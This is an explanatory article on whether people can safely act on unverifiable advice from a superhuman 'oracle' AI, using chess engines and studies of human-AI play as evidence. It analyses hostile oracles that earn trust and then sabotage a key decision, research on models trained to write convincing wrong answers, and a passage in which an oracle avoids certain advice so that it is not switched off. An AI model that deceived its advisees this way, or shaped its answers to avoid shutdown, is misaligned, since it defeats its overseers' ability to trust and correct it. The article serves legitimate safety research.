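# Can humans safely act on advice from a superhuman oracle they cannot verify? The evidence from chess

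## Oracles, chess engines and what it means to verify advice

In AI safety research, an oracle is an AI system that can affect the world only through the answers it gives. The person or program that receives an answer and decides what to do is the advisee. Chess players have had a narrow version of this arrangement for decades. A chess engine is a program that evaluates positions and recommends moves, and engines have become far stronger than people since IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Players consult them constantly, often without understanding why a recommended move is good. Chess therefore has a long record of how people use advice from a system much stronger than they are.

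### Why build an oracle first

The Alignment Forum's *Oracle AI* entry credits the philosopher Nick Bostrom with the name. Bostrom (2005) made an early case for oracles in *Re: Passive AI*, a message to a mailing list. He thought an oracle's goal might be easier to write down than the goal of an AI that acts. His example was an instruction to find the most accurate answer possible within five seconds, using certain circuits and certain sources of information, and to print it on ten pages. The alternative under discussion was a machine that would remake the world in line with humanity's "extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they had thought it through. An oracle would also let its builders ask what a more ambitious AI would do before they switched one on.

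Bostrom was tentative about all this, and the message quotes a sharp objection from Michael Wilson, another member of the list, that anyone who asks an oracle for a plan and then carries it out has let the machine reshape the world, with a person as the go-between. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) later found, in *Thinking inside the box*, that even an AI limited to answering questions presents considerable challenges. Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues (2020), in *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety*, called the approach only moderately promising and expected it to work for a short period at best. They still thought it worth studying because the stakes are so high and the alternatives so hard.

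### Competence and intention

An advisee can doubt whether the oracle is competent and whether it wants the advisee to succeed. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Dreams of Friendliness*, raised the second doubt by asking whether an oracle would care about the consequences of its answers as the questioner does, and so warn of harm the questioner had not thought to ask about. A friendly oracle wants the advisee to succeed. Miller and colleagues call a hostile oracle, which wants the advisee to fail, "anti-aligned".

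An adviser's competence can be judged by its results, since one that keeps beating everyone at chess is good at chess. Its intentions are much harder to judge because, as Miller and colleagues point out, a hostile oracle can send any message that a friendly one can. Proof of competence can even increase doubts about intentions. A weak player who wants someone to lose will suggest moves that look bad, but a very strong one can suggest moves that look fine until the opponent punishes them several turns later.

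Ordinary chess engines raise doubts only about competence. Stockfish, the leading free engine, searches for the best move for whichever side is to play, regardless of who is using it. That is why Miller and colleagues proposed training chess oracles, some of them hostile. Most of the evidence from chess concerns honest advice that the player cannot fully understand, which is an easier problem than the one Yudkowsky raised.

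### What an engine puts out

For a given position, an engine typically produces a move, a line of play and an evaluation. The line is the predicted sequence of moves if both sides play well. The evaluation is a number that rates how good the position is. Its traditional unit is the centipawn, or hundredth of a pawn, so +100 means an advantage worth about one extra pawn. Some engines instead use expected score, which is the average result of a game, counting a win as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. An expected score of 0.75 could mean equal numbers of wins and draws, or three wins for every loss.

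Both numbers are estimates. In principle, every chess position has an exact value of 1, 0.5 or 0, which a computer could find by working backwards from finished games. Miller and colleagues explain that chess as a whole has far too many positions for this, and that the method has succeeded only for endings with a handful of pieces left. An engine instead searches some moves ahead and estimates the value of the positions it reaches.

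Even an exact value would not show how hard a position is to play. Two positions can both be theoretical draws, though one is so simple that no grandmaster would lose it and the other is full of traps. The better choice for an advisee depends on who is playing, but an evaluation that assumes strong play by both sides does not reflect that.

An engine also gives no reasons, but human listeners tend to supply them. Anicker (2025), in *When machines take over*, studied 271 hours of transcribed commentary on top tournaments and counted 158 cases of the phrase "the engine says" or "the computer says", although engines usually produce no language. Commentators also spoke of what the computer "thinks", "likes" and "wants". Anicker regards this as an efficient way to deal with such a program, and it probably is, but it also makes a number without reasons sound like an argument.

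### How far engines are ahead

Chess measures strength with the Elo rating, a number for each player such that the difference between two ratings predicts the expected score between them. If a player is rated *d* points above the opponent, the player's expected score is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Equal ratings give 0.5. A lead of 200 points gives about 0.76, and a lead of 400 gives about 0.91.

ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026) lists Magnus Carlsen as the top-rated human in December 2026, at 2804, with Fabiano Caruana and Hikaru Nakamura 12 points behind. The testing group CCRL (2026) plays chess programs against one another, and Stockfish 17.1 led its blitz (fast chess) list of 16 May at 3792. The gap of 988 points gives Stockfish an expected score per game of E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−2.47)), or about 0.997. Over a thousand games Carlsen could expect between three and four points, the equivalent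 of seven draws and no wins. Stockfish's developers report that version 19 gains up to 44 points on version 18, but even another hundred points would raise E only to 0.998.

The 988 figure should be read with caution because human and engine ratings are on separate scales. Elo ratings are calculated from results within a pool of players, and only differences within that pool are meaningful. Adding 300 points to everyone's rating would not change any prediction. Carlsen does not play in CCRL's pool. The ratings of a single engine, Reckless 0.9.0, show how much scales can differ. It is rated 3766 on CCRL's blitz list and 3612 in *CEGT* (Werner, 2026), a bulletin from another testing group. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) gives it 3822 in one chess variant with shuffled starting positions and 4101 in another.

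Against Carlsen's 2804, those four ratings give expected scores from 0.990 to 0.999. The rating gap is therefore uncertain by hundreds of points, but the practical conclusion barely changes. Rough evidence that doesn't depend on rating lists supports the same conclusion. Stockfish's developers estimated in 2020 that version 11, on an ordinary four-core computer, could play level with the human champion using a thousandth of the champion's time. If the champion had two hours, the engine would have about seven seconds for the whole game. Anicker writes that no elite player could hope to win a single game against the best engine.

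### Three ways to verify advice

Verifying advice means establishing that it is good without relying on the adviser's word. The person receiving it can do this by following the reasoning, checking the result independently, or waiting for the outcome.

Following the reasoning means checking that every step of the argument holds. This can be done before acting, and it works even if the adviser is a liar, but it is limited by how much a person can read. According to figures Anicker cites, a grandmaster may calculate 100 positions in a turn and a machine more than ten million, so nobody can retrace an engine's search. A summary in words does not solve this problem. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (Ciancarini and Pareschi, 2026), a survey of recent chess research, warns that a language model's fluent explanation of a move may be wrong, or unrelated to the process that chose the move.

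A person can check advice independently without understanding how the adviser reached it. A chess player, for example, can analyse the same position with a second engine. This check is less useful if the two engines are not independent, and it is easy to overestimate how independent they are. Stockfish's developers trained version 19 on hundreds of billions of positions rescored with a network from Leela, a rival engine built on different principles. When Stockfish and Leela agree, part of the agreement may come from that shared training.

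The most direct way to test advice is to wait for the outcome, but this is often the least useful test because the outcome comes after the decision. A single game is also weak evidence, since the player who makes the better moves doesn't always win. Suppose advice raises a player's expected score from 0.50 to 0.55 per game, a gain of about 35 Elo points. If no games are drawn, the result of a single game has a standard deviation of about 0.5. It would then take about 400 games for a gain of 0.05 to reach two standard errors, the usual threshold for distinguishing an effect from luck.

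Pieces of advice differ greatly in how much an advisee can verify by reading alone. In the position below, capital letters are White's pieces, lowercase letters are Black's, and White is to move.

```
8  .  .  .  .  .  .  k  .
7  .  .  .  .  .  p  p  p
6  .  r  .  .  .  .  .  .
5  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
4  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
3  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
2  P  .  .  .  .  P  P  P
1  .  .  .  R  .  .  K  .
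   a  b  c  d  e  f  g  h
```

The advice is to move the rook from d1 to d8. Anyone who knows the rules can verify this advice in under a minute. From d8, the rook attacks the king along the top row. The king cannot escape, because two of its five neighbouring squares, f8 and h8, are on the rook's row, and Black's own pawns occupy the other three, f7, g7 and h7. Black's rook cannot capture on d8 or block the check on e8 or f8. The move is therefore checkmate, and the advice is right no matter who gave it or why.

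If Black's h-pawn is on h6 instead of h7 and everything else is unchanged, the king can escape to h7 and there is no mate. Suppose the engine now recommends pushing White's own h-pawn two squares, to h4. Part of the reason is easy to see, since White's king is also shut in behind its pawns and the push opens h2 for it. But pushing the pawn one square, to h3, would do the same. On h4 the pawn can advance again and cramp Black's pawns, but it can also become a target, and which of these matters more may not be clear for another twenty or thirty moves. Black has 21 legal replies to h4, and with about 20 choices at each turn, three moves by each side already make some 60 million sequences. A strong player will have an intuition about h4, quite possibly a good one, but cannot check it by reading through the moves, as a beginner can check the mate. The player can only ask another engine or play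 the position out many times.

Advice of this kind has influenced how people play chess. In 2017, DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and then beat Stockfish with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses. Miller and colleagues report anecdotally that top players have pushed their h-pawns more often since.

### Chess as a model, and its limits

Chess suits the question because the advisee has a clear goal, winning, so a dispute about whether advice was good never turns into a dispute about values. Researchers can also grade the advice afterwards by giving a strong engine plenty of time to compare the move played with the alternatives. ChessBase advertises software with access to six billion games from the website Lichess, so there is a lot of material to grade. People and machines face the same positions under the same rules, which makes comparing them far cleaner than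 in medicine or law.

Ciancarini and Pareschi mapped 84 groups of studies published from 2023 to 2026 and found that most of the work was on assessing positions and choosing moves. Much less of it was on explanation and collaboration between people and AI, which are the topics closest to the oracle problem.

Acting safely on advice is harder outside chess. The rules of chess are fixed and players can see the whole position, whereas someone who asks an oracle for a cancer drug cannot list everything that a bad answer might damage. A chess player who follows bad advice loses only a game and can play another, so they can wait to see how the advice turns out. Players also have many engines they already trust. Stockfish is free and its code is open, and CCRL's list draws on games by 2,782 programs. The first oracle of its kind might have no equal to check it against. If people handle advice badly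 even in chess, that is a bad sign for oracles, but good results there are only mildly reassuring.

Time pressure makes chess the harder case in one respect. A tournament player has minutes to accept or reject a move, and an opponent waiting to exploit a mistake. People consulting an oracle about a drug could take months and run a trial before putting the drug into general use.

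## When following unverifiable advice pays: the theory

For their friendly and hostile chess oracles, Miller and colleagues offered a training plan and some game theory, but no experiment.

### The four-player scheme

The plan needs an advisee, an opponent, a friendly oracle and a hostile oracle, all of them AIs at first. The advisee plays a normal game against the opponent. At the start, the advisee is randomly assigned one of the oracles, and it knows the odds but not which one it got. Before every move the oracle sends a message, which could contain one suggested move, several, or moves with reasons. The oracles have more computing power than the advisee and so play much better.

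All four would learn roughly as AlphaZero did, by playing many games and adjusting to the results. The friendly oracle learns which messages make the advisee win, the hostile one learns which messages make it lose, and the advisee learns when to listen. People could take over as advisees later, but no person could play the millions of games training requires.

The opponent would train separately, without any information about oracles, because Miller and colleagues expect people to ask a powerful oracle about the natural world first. A disease, for example, does not behave differently when doctors have an oracle. They also want the advisee and the opponent to be equally strong without help, so that any advantage comes from the advice. Two copies of one program might not be equally strong, since training with oracles would probably change how the advisee plays alone. The experimenters would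 have to test both players without oracles and adjust their computing power until they matched.

The advisee would pick a move before reading the message, and could then only keep that move or switch to a suggested one, which would show whether the advice changed anything. The experiment would mainly measure how likely an oracle must be to be friendly before the trained advisee listens at all. A cut-off of 40% would be worse news than one of 20%. Miller and colleagues would also vary the length of the messages, the gap in skill and whether the advisee can ask questions. As extensions, they mention letting a friendly and a hostile oracle debate in front of the advisee, and testing "counterfactual" oracles, which earn rewards only when nobody reads their answers.

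Miller and colleagues acknowledge that practice against chess oracles would not prepare anyone for a machine that could manipulate its controllers into acting against their own interests. They also warn that developers who outwit a chess oracle might wrongly conclude that they can handle a powerful one. Hostile oracles could be dangerous in other fields too. One that learned to hide flaws in simulated bridges would produce plans that someone might build from, maliciously or by mistake. A hostile oracle in biology would in effect be searching for weapons that look like cures. Miller and colleagues suggest erasing some of these strategies before anyone sees them. Their shorter 2021 version omits the sections on limits and dangers but keeps the warning about overconfident developers.

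Nobody appears to have built the full scheme in the six years since, though several groups have built parts of it. Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester (2026), in *Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters*, had groups of language-model agents choose chess moves together, and found that warning them about a possible deceiver helped when there was one and hurt when there was not. Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Lie*, trained an AI assistant that misled its human teammates in a trivia game. In *Deception Chess*, forum users played chess with three human advisers, one honest and two deceptive.

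### The break-even probability

Part of the answer needs no training runs. Take an advisee who cannot judge the advice at all, and who must either follow it or ignore it. Let *p* be the probability that the oracle is friendly. Let *g* be the gain from following a friendly oracle, and *l* the loss from following a hostile one, both compared with ignoring the advice. On average, following changes the result by

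p × g − (1 − p) × l

This is positive when

p > l / (g + l)

The threshold depends heavily on how much the advisee has to lose. The scores below are invented but reasonable for a player with a vastly stronger adviser.

| Decision | Result if ignored | Result if friendly | Result if hostile | g | l | Follow if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even position | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
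| Nearly lost position | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.05 | about 0.06 |
| Possible loss 1,000 times the gain | 0 | +1 | −1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | about 0.999 |

In the nearly lost position, the player should follow even an oracle that is 90% likely to be hostile, because bad advice can hardly worsen the player's chances. Miller and colleagues make the same point with a prize hidden behind one of *N* doors. A random guess finds it with probability 1/*N*, and a friendly oracle always points to it. Following the oracle is therefore better than guessing whenever *p* is above 1/*N*, which is 1% for a hundred doors. These cases are a problem for the chess experiment because an advisee with nothing to lose will follow any advice, so its behaviour can't show how well it judges advice. To detect this, Miller and colleagues would track the advisee's own estimate of its winning chances. Alternatively, they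 would use a form of go in which the margin counts, so that a player can always do worse.

The last row of the table is closer to what worries people about powerful oracles. Someone who is 99% sure the oracle is friendly should still refuse its advice, because following it would lose 9.01 units on average (0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 1,000). Chess has no decisions like this because a player can't score less than zero.

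The formula is crude because it considers one decision at a time and assumes that a friendly oracle is right. A friendly oracle that makes mistakes has a smaller *g*. And *l* varies, because a hostile oracle chooses its bad advice according to what the advisee will accept, and an advisee who accepts everything is likely to get the worst advice. The formula is still a useful benchmark for the experiment that Miller and colleagues wanted. Chess games start roughly even, so with the scores above, an advisee that listened only when *p* was over 50% would have learned no better strategy than blind obedience. A cut-off of 40% or 20% would mean that it could tell some good advice from bad.

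### Why a good record may be no evidence

The obvious way to become surer of an oracle is to watch it for a while. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows when this works. In terms of odds, it is

odds of friendliness after the record = odds before × P(record if friendly) / P(record if hostile)

Suppose an oracle is equally likely to be friendly or hostile, and that a friendly oracle always gives good advice while a hostile one does so nine times out of ten. A hostile oracle then has a 12% chance (0.9^20) of giving 20 good recommendations in a row. After such a run, the probability that the oracle is friendly rises from 0.50 to 0.89. It reaches 0.995 after 50 good recommendations and passes the 0.999 in the third case after 66.

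Suppose instead that the hostile oracle gives perfect advice until the one decision it wants to sabotage. Until then, friendly and hostile oracles are equally likely to produce the same record, so the likelihood ratio is 1. The record is evidence only that the oracle is competent, and the probability that it is friendly stays at 0.50 after 20 good recommendations or 20 million.

An oracle this patient would have difficulty in chess because it has to do its damage before the game ends. Miller and colleagues point out that every good move it recommends improves the advisee's position, perhaps until the advisee can win without further help. If it gives bad advice too early and the opponent doesn't punish the mistake, the advisee may notice and stop listening. Outside chess, there may be no deadline like the end of a game.

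Economists have studied the same problem with human advisers. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models people who must decide whether to trust an adviser whose motives they don't know. In the models, the adviser becomes credible by being accurate and useful, and in some situations benefits from exploiting that credibility to deceive. A thousand correct answers to small questions are therefore weak support for trusting an oracle on a large one, if a hostile oracle would have waited for the large question to deceive us.

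### Two doors and a trap

An advisee who wants evidence that an oracle is friendly has to look for behaviour that a hostile oracle would not copy. In game theory, a separating equilibrium is a stable pattern of behaviour in which different types of player act differently, so an observer can tell them apart. In a pooling equilibrium, they act alike and the observer learns nothing about their type. A friendly oracle benefits from separating, but a hostile one benefits from pooling, and benefits even more from convincing the advisee that it has passed a test only a friendly oracle could pass.

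Miller and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which the advisee must open two doors out of many. There is a large prize behind one door, a small prize behind another and nothing behind the rest. Only the oracle knows where the prizes are. The oracle names a door, the advisee opens one, and then they repeat both steps. Suppose there are ten doors and the prizes are worth 100 and 10.

A friendly oracle's first tip is the door with the great prize. An advisee who opens it and finds 100 can trust the second tip as well, and collects another 10. A hostile oracle could earn the same trust by revealing the great prize, but it would give up 100 only to keep the advisee from winning 10. It names an empty door instead, and the advisee, now knowing that the oracle is hostile, ignores the second tip. The advisee therefore wins more on average by following the first tip than by opening two doors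 at random, provided the oracle has more than a 10% chance of being friendly.

Now suppose one of the empty doors hides a trap that causes a loss of 1,000, but only if that door is opened second. Giving away the great prize is now worthwhile for a hostile oracle, because it gives up 100 for a chance to inflict a loss of 1,000. The hostile oracle will copy anything a friendly one does to earn trust for the second door, and Miller and colleagues conclude that no separating equilibrium exists.

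The threshold formula applies again once the advisee has found the great prize of 100 and must open one of the nine remaining doors. Choosing at random loses 110 on average, because of the trap, while the tip leads either to the small prize or to the trap. Compared with choosing at random, following the tip is 120 better if it leads to the small prize (*g*) and 890 worse if it leads to the trap (*l*), so the advisee should follow it only if it is more than 88% sure of the oracle. If hostile oracles always give away the great prize, the advisee is no surer of the oracle after finding it than it was at the start.

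Read literally, the rules allow an escape that Miller and colleagues do not discuss. A friendly oracle could name the trapped door *first*, when opening it does no harm. A hostile oracle would not do the same, because it would lose its only means of causing harm. If the advisee can recognise a disarmed trap, they can again tell the two types of oracle apart. But if a disarmed trap looks like an empty room, a hostile oracle can pass as friendly by naming a door with nothing behind it, and the original conclusion stands. An oracle can apparently prove that it is friendly by giving up the means to do harm, provided the advisee can see that it has done so.

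### Why a friendly oracle may recommend a weaker move

Even a friendly oracle that knows the best move may help more by recommending a weaker one that the advisee is more likely to accept. Endgame databases (computer tables of perfect play with few pieces) have shown that perfect play can look strange or simply bad to people, and a suspicious advisee will reject a move that looks bad. Suppose the best move would raise the advisee's expected score from 0.50 to 0.80, but looks so odd that the advisee would accept it only one time in five. A plainer move would raise the score only to 0.65, but the advisee would accept it nine times in ten. Recommending the best move gives an average score of 0.56, and recommending the plainer one gives about 0.64.

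Concern for future influence can make this worse. *Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) analysed an adviser who wants exactly what the listener wants but whom the listener suspects of bias. The adviser has a reason to lie now to avoid looking biased and keep its influence over later decisions. If it cares enough about its reputation, it conveys no information. *Bad Reputation* (Ely and Välimäki, 2003) found a case in which the wish to look good destroys the entire value of the relationship, although the loss is avoidable when everyone involved has long-run goals. A later paper, *When is Reputation Bad?*, traced the effect to situations where listeners can leave and anything that would persuade them to stay might also be a sign of a bad adviser.

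People who can switch an oracle off have the same option as listeners who can walk away. If they believed that hostile oracles like to recommend queen sacrifices, a friendly oracle that wanted to stay switched on would avoid recommending one, even when it wins. Whether a real oracle would act like this depends on its training. An oracle that learned to maximise the quality of each answer separately would have no reason to protect its reputation.

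Even a player who trusts an engine can be better off with a weaker move, if it is one they can follow up. Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024), in *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, note that players often copy an engine's move and then don't know how to continue. They built engines to suit a weak partner and tested them in a form of team chess, where a coin toss before each move decides whether the strong or the weak member of the team plays it. The weak partner was a version of Maia, a program that imitates human players, in this case those rated about 1100. With Maia as its partner, the best of the new engines scored about 66% against a team of the engine Leela and another Maia. In ordinary chess, it scored only 14% against Leela. The new engine had the advantage of a model of how the other players would move, but the results show how much the best move and the most useful one can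 differ.

*Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea on people. It used a program that recommends the move with the best expected result if a player of the advisee's rating plays the rest of the game. Twenty players played 600 games, each starting just after one move chosen by this program, Stockfish or a human player. Players rated under 2000 did significantly better after the program's moves than after Stockfish's, and in the weakest group the gap in win rate was more than 35 percentage points. Players rated 2000 to 2400 did equally well with both.

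These gaps are much bigger than they would be in normal play, because Narayanan and colleagues chose positions where they expected a large difference. In simulations from random positions, the program's moves beat Stockfish's by just over 2 percentage points for players rated 800 and by about 0.3 for players rated 2400. Stockfish's moves became the better choice once the adviser intervened often enough, because what the player would do alone matters less when the adviser will help with the next move.

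This makes it harder to use a second engine as a check. If an advisee compares every recommendation with Stockfish's, a friendly oracle that allows for the advisee's weaknesses will regularly seem to give bad advice.

### Following only what one understands

Miller and colleagues say the best strategy may be to follow only advice that the advisee can understand. If trained advisees ended up doing this, they argue, it would suggest that comprehensibility is also the key to handling powerful oracles. The rule is attractive because it limits what a hostile oracle can do, but it also makes the advisee reject a friendly oracle's good advice when they can't understand it.

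In the even position above, following everything gives 0.95 with a friendly oracle and 0.05 with a hostile one. An advisee who follows only the advice it understands might get 0.65 and 0.45 instead. The figure for the hostile oracle is below 0.50 because the advisee still follows some bad advice. These numbers are again invented.

| Probability of friendliness | Ignore all advice | Follow all advice | Follow only what one understands |
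|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.49 |
| 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.63 |

The rule lowers the break-even probability from 0.50 to 0.25, and it is the best of the three policies up to a probability of about 0.57. Above that, the protection no longer makes up for the good advice the rule rejects. At 0.90, the advisee gives up almost a quarter of a point per game. For a decision with a catastrophic downside, even a very restrictive rule could be worth the loss of good advice.

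How much a friendly oracle can still contribute depends on how much of its advice the advisee can follow. In chess, that may be little. *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* (2025) concludes that the lines engines recommend often exceed the cognitive limits of most players, especially non-experts. Better explanations would help with some of these lines, but Hamade and colleagues point out that certain moves may have no short explanation. The pawn push to h4 in the earlier example could be one of them. That leaves advice that is hard to find but easy to check, like the rook move to d8 that gives mate, which is still useful because players often overlook such moves.

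The protection against a hostile oracle is weaker than it seems, because advice that seems comprehensible can still be wrong. Miller and colleagues show this with an advisee who must choose the input to a mathematical function and wants the highest possible output. If the advisee can easily calculate the output, a hostile oracle can only waste a little of its time. If the advisee can only estimate the output, both oracles will suggest inputs that look good by that estimate, and the real value will probably be either much better or much worse than it looks. The estimate would be sensible for a random input, but it is misleading here because the oracle chose the input to look good.

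Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, saw this happen with people. Their experiment is probably the closest yet to the four-player scheme, though it uses school mathematics instead of chess and has no opponent. They trained a language model to write solutions in two roles. It was rewarded in the "helpful" role for solutions that were correct and convincing, and in the "sneaky" role for solutions that were wrong and convincing. A smaller model, the verifier, learned to tell correct solutions from wrong ones, and several rounds of practice made it harder to fool. People checking solutions under time pressure became better at judging the helpful ones but worse at judging the sneaky ones. The sneaky solutions had become subtler, and the people, unlike the verifier, had not practised against a hostile adviser.

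Kirchner and colleagues also found that the helpful model was most accurate when trained only to be correct, but its solutions were then hard for people to check. Training it to be checkable as well kept the solutions readable but lost some accuracy, a reduction known as the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) proposes to reduce the tax by having one model find the answer and another turn it into a proof that a verifier can check. That could work well in mathematics, but it is less promising for a chess move like h4, which may have no short proof. The training by Kirchner and colleagues also relied on problems with known answers, and people would presumably want an oracle for questions without them.

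*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil et al., 2021) studies a game in which a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a weaker verifier. It proves that the game has bad solutions if the prover commits to its strategy first, and good ones if the verifier commits first or both choose at once. This gives a chess player a reason to decide before the game what to require of a surprising recommendation, such as a line the player can check against every reply for three moves, and to keep to that requirement when the oracle suggests a beautiful sacrifice.

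## Experiments in which the engine's advice is correct

Even when a friendly oracle recommends the best move, the player may have to choose many later moves alone. Several experiments have tested whether correct advice still helps chess players in that situation.

### A move or a warning

In *Action vs. attention signals for human-AI collaboration* (2025), Poulidis, Ge and colleagues studied about 300 players from 55 countries, ranging from amateurs to professionals and including 36 with master titles. They played full games under three conditions. In some games, a program revealed the best move at certain critical moments (an action signal). In others, it marked the same moments as important but left the player to find the move (an attention signal). In the rest, players had no help.

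Players did better with either signal than with no help. Action signals, which supply the answer, improved the immediate move more. But on the moves that followed, players made more mistakes and took longer to decide after an action signal, and played better after an attention signal.

Poulidis and colleagues call the decline the "uncharted waters" effect. In their view, being given a move interrupts the player's thinking and reduces effort, leaving the player less prepared for the next decision. One participant quoted in INSEAD Knowledge's *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do* said, "I got lazy and just trusted the (action) signals without calculating." The slower moves afterwards fit this explanation, since a player who skipped the calculation has to start it a move later.

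The problem could also be the position itself. The best move may lead to a position the player would never have chosen, where only precise play keeps the advantage. Players could counter laziness by making themselves calculate before accepting a move, but that extra effort may not be enough if the problem is the position.

For expert players, attention signals delivered over 70% of the benefit of action signals. Less experienced players gained less from attention signals and often needed more explicit help, presumably because a warning is only useful to someone who can find the move after looking harder. The result is encouraging for the oracle problem because a player who finds the move has a reason for it that doesn't depend on the adviser's word, and the adviser has revealed very little. But the article reports only the direction of the other effects, not their size, so the 70% could be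 a share of a large benefit or a small one.

These results show what Ciancarini and Pareschi call augmentation, meaning that people do better with AI than without it. They distinguish this from synergy, in which the team also does better than the AI alone. We shouldn't expect synergy here, because a player who gets a few moves from an engine is still far weaker than the engine. The case for leaving the decision to a person therefore has to rest on something other than playing strength.

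### Help on request

Some of the same researchers also ran a 12-week experiment with more than 200 chess-club students. Knowledge at Wharton identifies this experiment as the subject of the paper *Self-Regulated AI Use Hinders Long-Term Learning*. According to *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, the training program's website, the program alerted every student at critical positions. After moving, students learned whether they had found the best move and, if not, what it was and why it mattered. The researchers randomly selected some students to also get a button that revealed the best move.

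Learning gains were 64% without the button and 30% with it. The loss was concentrated in positions that were difficult but within the student's reach, where looking for the answer would have taught the most. Students with the button asked for more help as the weeks went by, although INSEAD Knowledge reports that they knew they were relying on it too much.

They also completed fewer training games, so less practice may explain part of the gap. The experiment measured what students learned, not how well they play with an engine beside them. The result still matters for anyone who plans to consult an oracle repeatedly, because a person who learns less from each answer will be worse at judging the next one.

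### The best move and the best advice

The best move can still be bad advice if the player doesn't know how to follow it up. Suppose a player can choose between two endings. The engine's move leaves a king, bishop and knight against a lone king, which is a forced win but can take 33 accurate moves. Many club players never learn the method, and the opponent can claim a draw if 50 moves pass without a capture or a pawn move. The other move keeps more pieces on the board and leads to a theoretical draw, but the opponent has to defend carefully and the player risks almost nothing by trying to win.

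Suppose a weak player manages the checkmate 20% of the time, an equally weak opponent loses the other ending 50% of the time, and their remaining games are drawn. Suppose also that strong players manage the checkmate 95% of the time and lose the other ending to strong opponents only 10% of the time. These percentages are invented, but the checkmate really is difficult.

| Both players are | Expected score after the engine's move | Expected score after the other move |
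|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Strong | 0.975 | 0.55 |
| Weak | 0.60 | 0.75 |

The engine correctly evaluates its move as a win and the other as a draw, but the weak player should choose the other move, which is worth 0.15 more to them.

Narayanan and colleagues express the difference with two quantities. V(s) is the expected score when a player of a given rating plays on from position *s* without help. Q(s, a) is the expected score when the player first makes move *a* and then plays on without help. An engine estimates something else, which is the value of the move if perfect play follows. The gain from a single piece of advice is

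gain = Q(s, a) − V(s)

If the weak player in the example would choose the engine's move one time in three without advice, V is 0.70. Recommending the other move then gains 0.05, and recommending the engine's move loses 0.10, so the player would do better with no advice than with the objectively best move.

The formula also shows when advice is most valuable. An adviser that can speak only once per game should do so where the gain is largest, but it doesn't know which positions are still to come, so it has to weigh the gain available now against the chance of a bigger one later. Narayanan and colleagues described this problem but did not test a solution.

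### Predicting what the player will do

Calculating Q requires a forecast of how the player will continue. An ordinary engine set to a low rating is a poor substitute for a human player. *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help* (2026) found that people rated about 1500 on Lichess convert an advantage into a win less reliably than an engine set to 1500.

Maia, a program that imitates human players, was an early attempt to forecast their moves more accurately. McIlroy-Young and colleagues introduced it in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020). They wanted it to match people's decisions in each position, because a program can be as accurate as people overall and still make quite different mistakes. The first Maia used a separate neural network for each rating band, and later versions used a single network that takes the rating as an input.

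*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) introduced Maia-3 and compared it with earlier models on 884,049 positions from online blitz games. The original Maia predicted the player's move 51.6% of the time, Maia-2 52.0%, Allie (another group's model) 55.9%, and Maia-3 57.1%. No model could get close to 100%, because players of the same strength often choose different moves in the same position. Besides the most likely move, an adviser also needs to know how often the player will make a serious mistake, even if that mistake is never the most likely move.

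These tests left out positions after a player's clock first dropped below 30 seconds, as did the training data for the Maia models. Dziwniel and Lu (2026), in *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, examined what is lost by leaving them out. They trained two nearly identical models on games that included time trouble and gave only one of them information about the clock.

People play much worse when they are short of time. In Dziwniel and Lu's sample, players lost an average of 60 centipawns per move when they had more than half their time left, and 136 when they had less than 5%. With less than 5% left, the model with the clock came within 1.4 centipawns of the human average, while the model without it lost 14.9 fewer than people did. People blundered in 11.6% of these positions, the model with the clock in 11.4%, and the model without it in 9.5%. When Dziwniel and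 Lu gave the model with the clock a false reading that showed plenty of time, its blunder rate on the same positions fell to 9.0%.

An adviser that ignores the clock will overestimate players in time trouble. It may recommend a move that needs careful follow-up to a player with only a few seconds left. Narayanan and colleagues' model has this limitation because its only inputs are the position and the player's rating.

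### Half a million positions and 600 games

Narayanan and colleagues started with a neural network from the engine Leela and retrained it on 256 million positions from online games between players rated 400 to 2800. For any position and rating, the retrained network estimates how likely a person is to play each move and what result to expect if people of that rating play on. The second estimate lets the program rank moves by Q, and Narayanan and colleagues call its top choice "Valuemax".

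The simulation used 100,000 random positions at each of five ratings from 800 to 2400. It compared the move the person had played, Stockfish's move and the Valuemax move. After each move, the network played both sides to the end of the game 64 times, at the original player's rating.

Valuemax did best at every rating. Among the weakest players, its win rate was about 2 percentage points higher than Stockfish's. That is a lot for one move, since all the win rates in the simulation, for every rating and every kind of move, fell within a range of about four points.

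However, the simulation is partly circular, because the network that chose the Valuemax moves also played out the games that graded them. If the network predicts human play incorrectly, it will choose the wrong moves and the simulated games will score them as good. Only games with real people can reveal that kind of error.

Many such games are needed because the differences are so small. If there are no draws, detecting a gap of 2 percentage points between two kinds of move at two standard errors takes about 10,000 games, and detecting a gap of 0.3, as among the strongest players, takes more than 400,000. The 20 participants came from local chess clubs and had about an hour each. Narayanan and colleagues therefore selected 100 positions in which the network predicted that Valuemax would beat both Stockfish's move and the player's likely choice by at least 20 percentage points.

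Each participant played 30 games, ten after each kind of move, with three minutes per game plus two seconds per move. The large gaps for players rated under 2000 show how much worse the best move can be as advice, but not how often it is worse, because every position was hand-picked.

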